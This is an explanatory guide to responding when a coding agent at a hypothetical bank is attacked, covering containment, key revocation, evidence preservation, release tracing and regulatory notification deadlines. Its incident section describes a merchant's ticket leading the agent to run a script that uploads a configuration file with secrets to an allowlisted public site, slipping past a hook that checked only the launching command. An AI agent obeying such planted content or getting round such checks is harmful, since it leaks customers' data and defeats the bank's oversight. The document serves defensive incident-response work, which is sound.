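Nobody has a reliable count of undetected attacks on coding assistants. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 13% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had suffered one. All 600 organisations surveyed had experienced a data breach, so they are not typical. The survey also covered AI in general and ended in February 2025, before coding agents were common. The 8% is best read as a sign that some firms lack the records to answer the question.

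More recent breaches in South Korea show the risk of relying on firms' own assessments. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange* reports that most financial firms rated their defences adequate in an emergency check. Two weeks after regulators released the results, three more firms disclosed breaches. One of them, Daishin Securities, noticed suspicious access on 17 October and reported it immediately. It confirmed that customer data had leaked only after ten days and a review of more than 60,000 signals, which looked like normal traffic.

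### An incident at the example bank

At 09:10 on a Tuesday, someone outside the bank tries to use a decoy key. The key's number traces it to a configuration file on a payments developer's laptop. The session log shows that on Monday afternoon her coding agent read a merchant's ticket, opened that file and ran a script. The script uploaded the file to a public code-hosting site, which was on the network allowlist because builds download a library from it. The hook had checked the command that started the script but not the steps inside the script.

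1. **Stop the agent.** The duty officer ends the session and any processes it started, then disconnects the laptop but leaves it on, because its memory may contain evidence. She blocks the ticket for every agent at the bank. If she couldn't identify the source, she would have to shut down all the editor agents and the review agent until she could.

2. **Revoke the secrets.** The file also contained three real keys, one of which opens a store of payment logs. After a breach of a key-sharing service that OpenCode runs, the security company Safeguard advised users to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). This avoids an outage when a key may have leaked. Here the thief is already trying keys, so the bank revokes all three immediately and accepts the interruption. It then tests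 each old key to confirm that it no longer works, a check that would have exposed Cline's mistake with its token.

3. **Preserve the context.** An investigator copies the full text of each turn, the filter's verdicts, the approvals, the instruction files and the versions of the model and agent to storage that nobody can alter. He also saves the original email before support staff delete it. Running the same request again may produce different actions, so the saved record is the best evidence of what the agent did. The bank asks the model supplier to keep its records too.

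4. **Trace commits and releases.** A search for the ticket number and the paragraph's fingerprint finds two more sessions. A colleague's agent had opened the ticket, and the review agent had read the paragraph in a pull request that quoted it. The three sessions produced or reviewed two commits, and one of them went into Monday night's release. The bank restores the previous release, and someone who worked on neither commit reviews both. Investigators also compare settings, hooks, instruction files and build caches with reviewed copies, because a planted change there could restart the attack.

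5. **Establish what the thief took.** The payment log store shows that someone used the stolen key at 08:52 from an unfamiliar address and downloaded files containing customers' names and account numbers. The first count of affected customers will probably be too low. KB Kookmin Bank raised its figure from 119 people to 2,210 after a detailed review with South Korea's financial supervisor.

### Deciding whether to notify supervisors

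The three rules start their clocks at different moments.

| Rule | What the bank must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, initial notification | A major incident affecting its technology | The bank classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no later than 24 hours after the bank became aware of the incident |
| DORA, intermediate report | An update, even if nothing has changed | The bank submits the initial notification | 72 hours |
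| DORA, final report | Causes, costs and remedies | The bank submits its latest intermediate report | One month |
| US banking agencies' rule | An incident that has materially disrupted the bank's services or operations, or is reasonably likely to | The bank determines that such an incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| New York's Part 500 | An incident that is reasonably likely to cause material harm to normal operations, that puts ransomware on a material part of the firm's systems, or that the firm must report to another authority | The firm determines that such an incident has occurred, including at a supplier | 72 hours |

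Under DORA, successful malicious access that may cause a loss of data can be enough to make an incident major. The example bank classifies its incident as major at 13:00 on Tuesday, so its initial notification is due by 17:00. If it had taken until 07:00 on Wednesday to do so, the notification would have been due by 09:10, when the 24-hour limit expired.

The American rule depends mainly on disruption, so stolen data alone may not trigger it. At 14:00, the payments team finds that restoring the old release will delay overnight transfers for a large share of customers. The bank decides that this is a material disruption and has until 02:00 on Thursday to tell its federal regulator. It makes the New York determination at the same time, which sets that deadline at 14:00 on Friday. Both deadlines depend on when the bank decides, but a bank that puts off deciding to gain time will have trouble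 defending the delay to an examiner.

Separate laws may also require the example bank to notify customers and data-protection authorities. Daishin reported its suspicions ten days before it could confirm a leak. The bank should likewise report a suspected leak before confirming it, and mark early figures as provisional.

The bank closes the incident only after the old keys fail, the releases are clean and the testers' reworded versions of the ticket no longer cause a forbidden outcome. It removes the code-hosting site from the network list, and builds get the library from the internal registry instead. It also moves the real keys out of the configuration file and replaces the decoy the thief tried with a new one.
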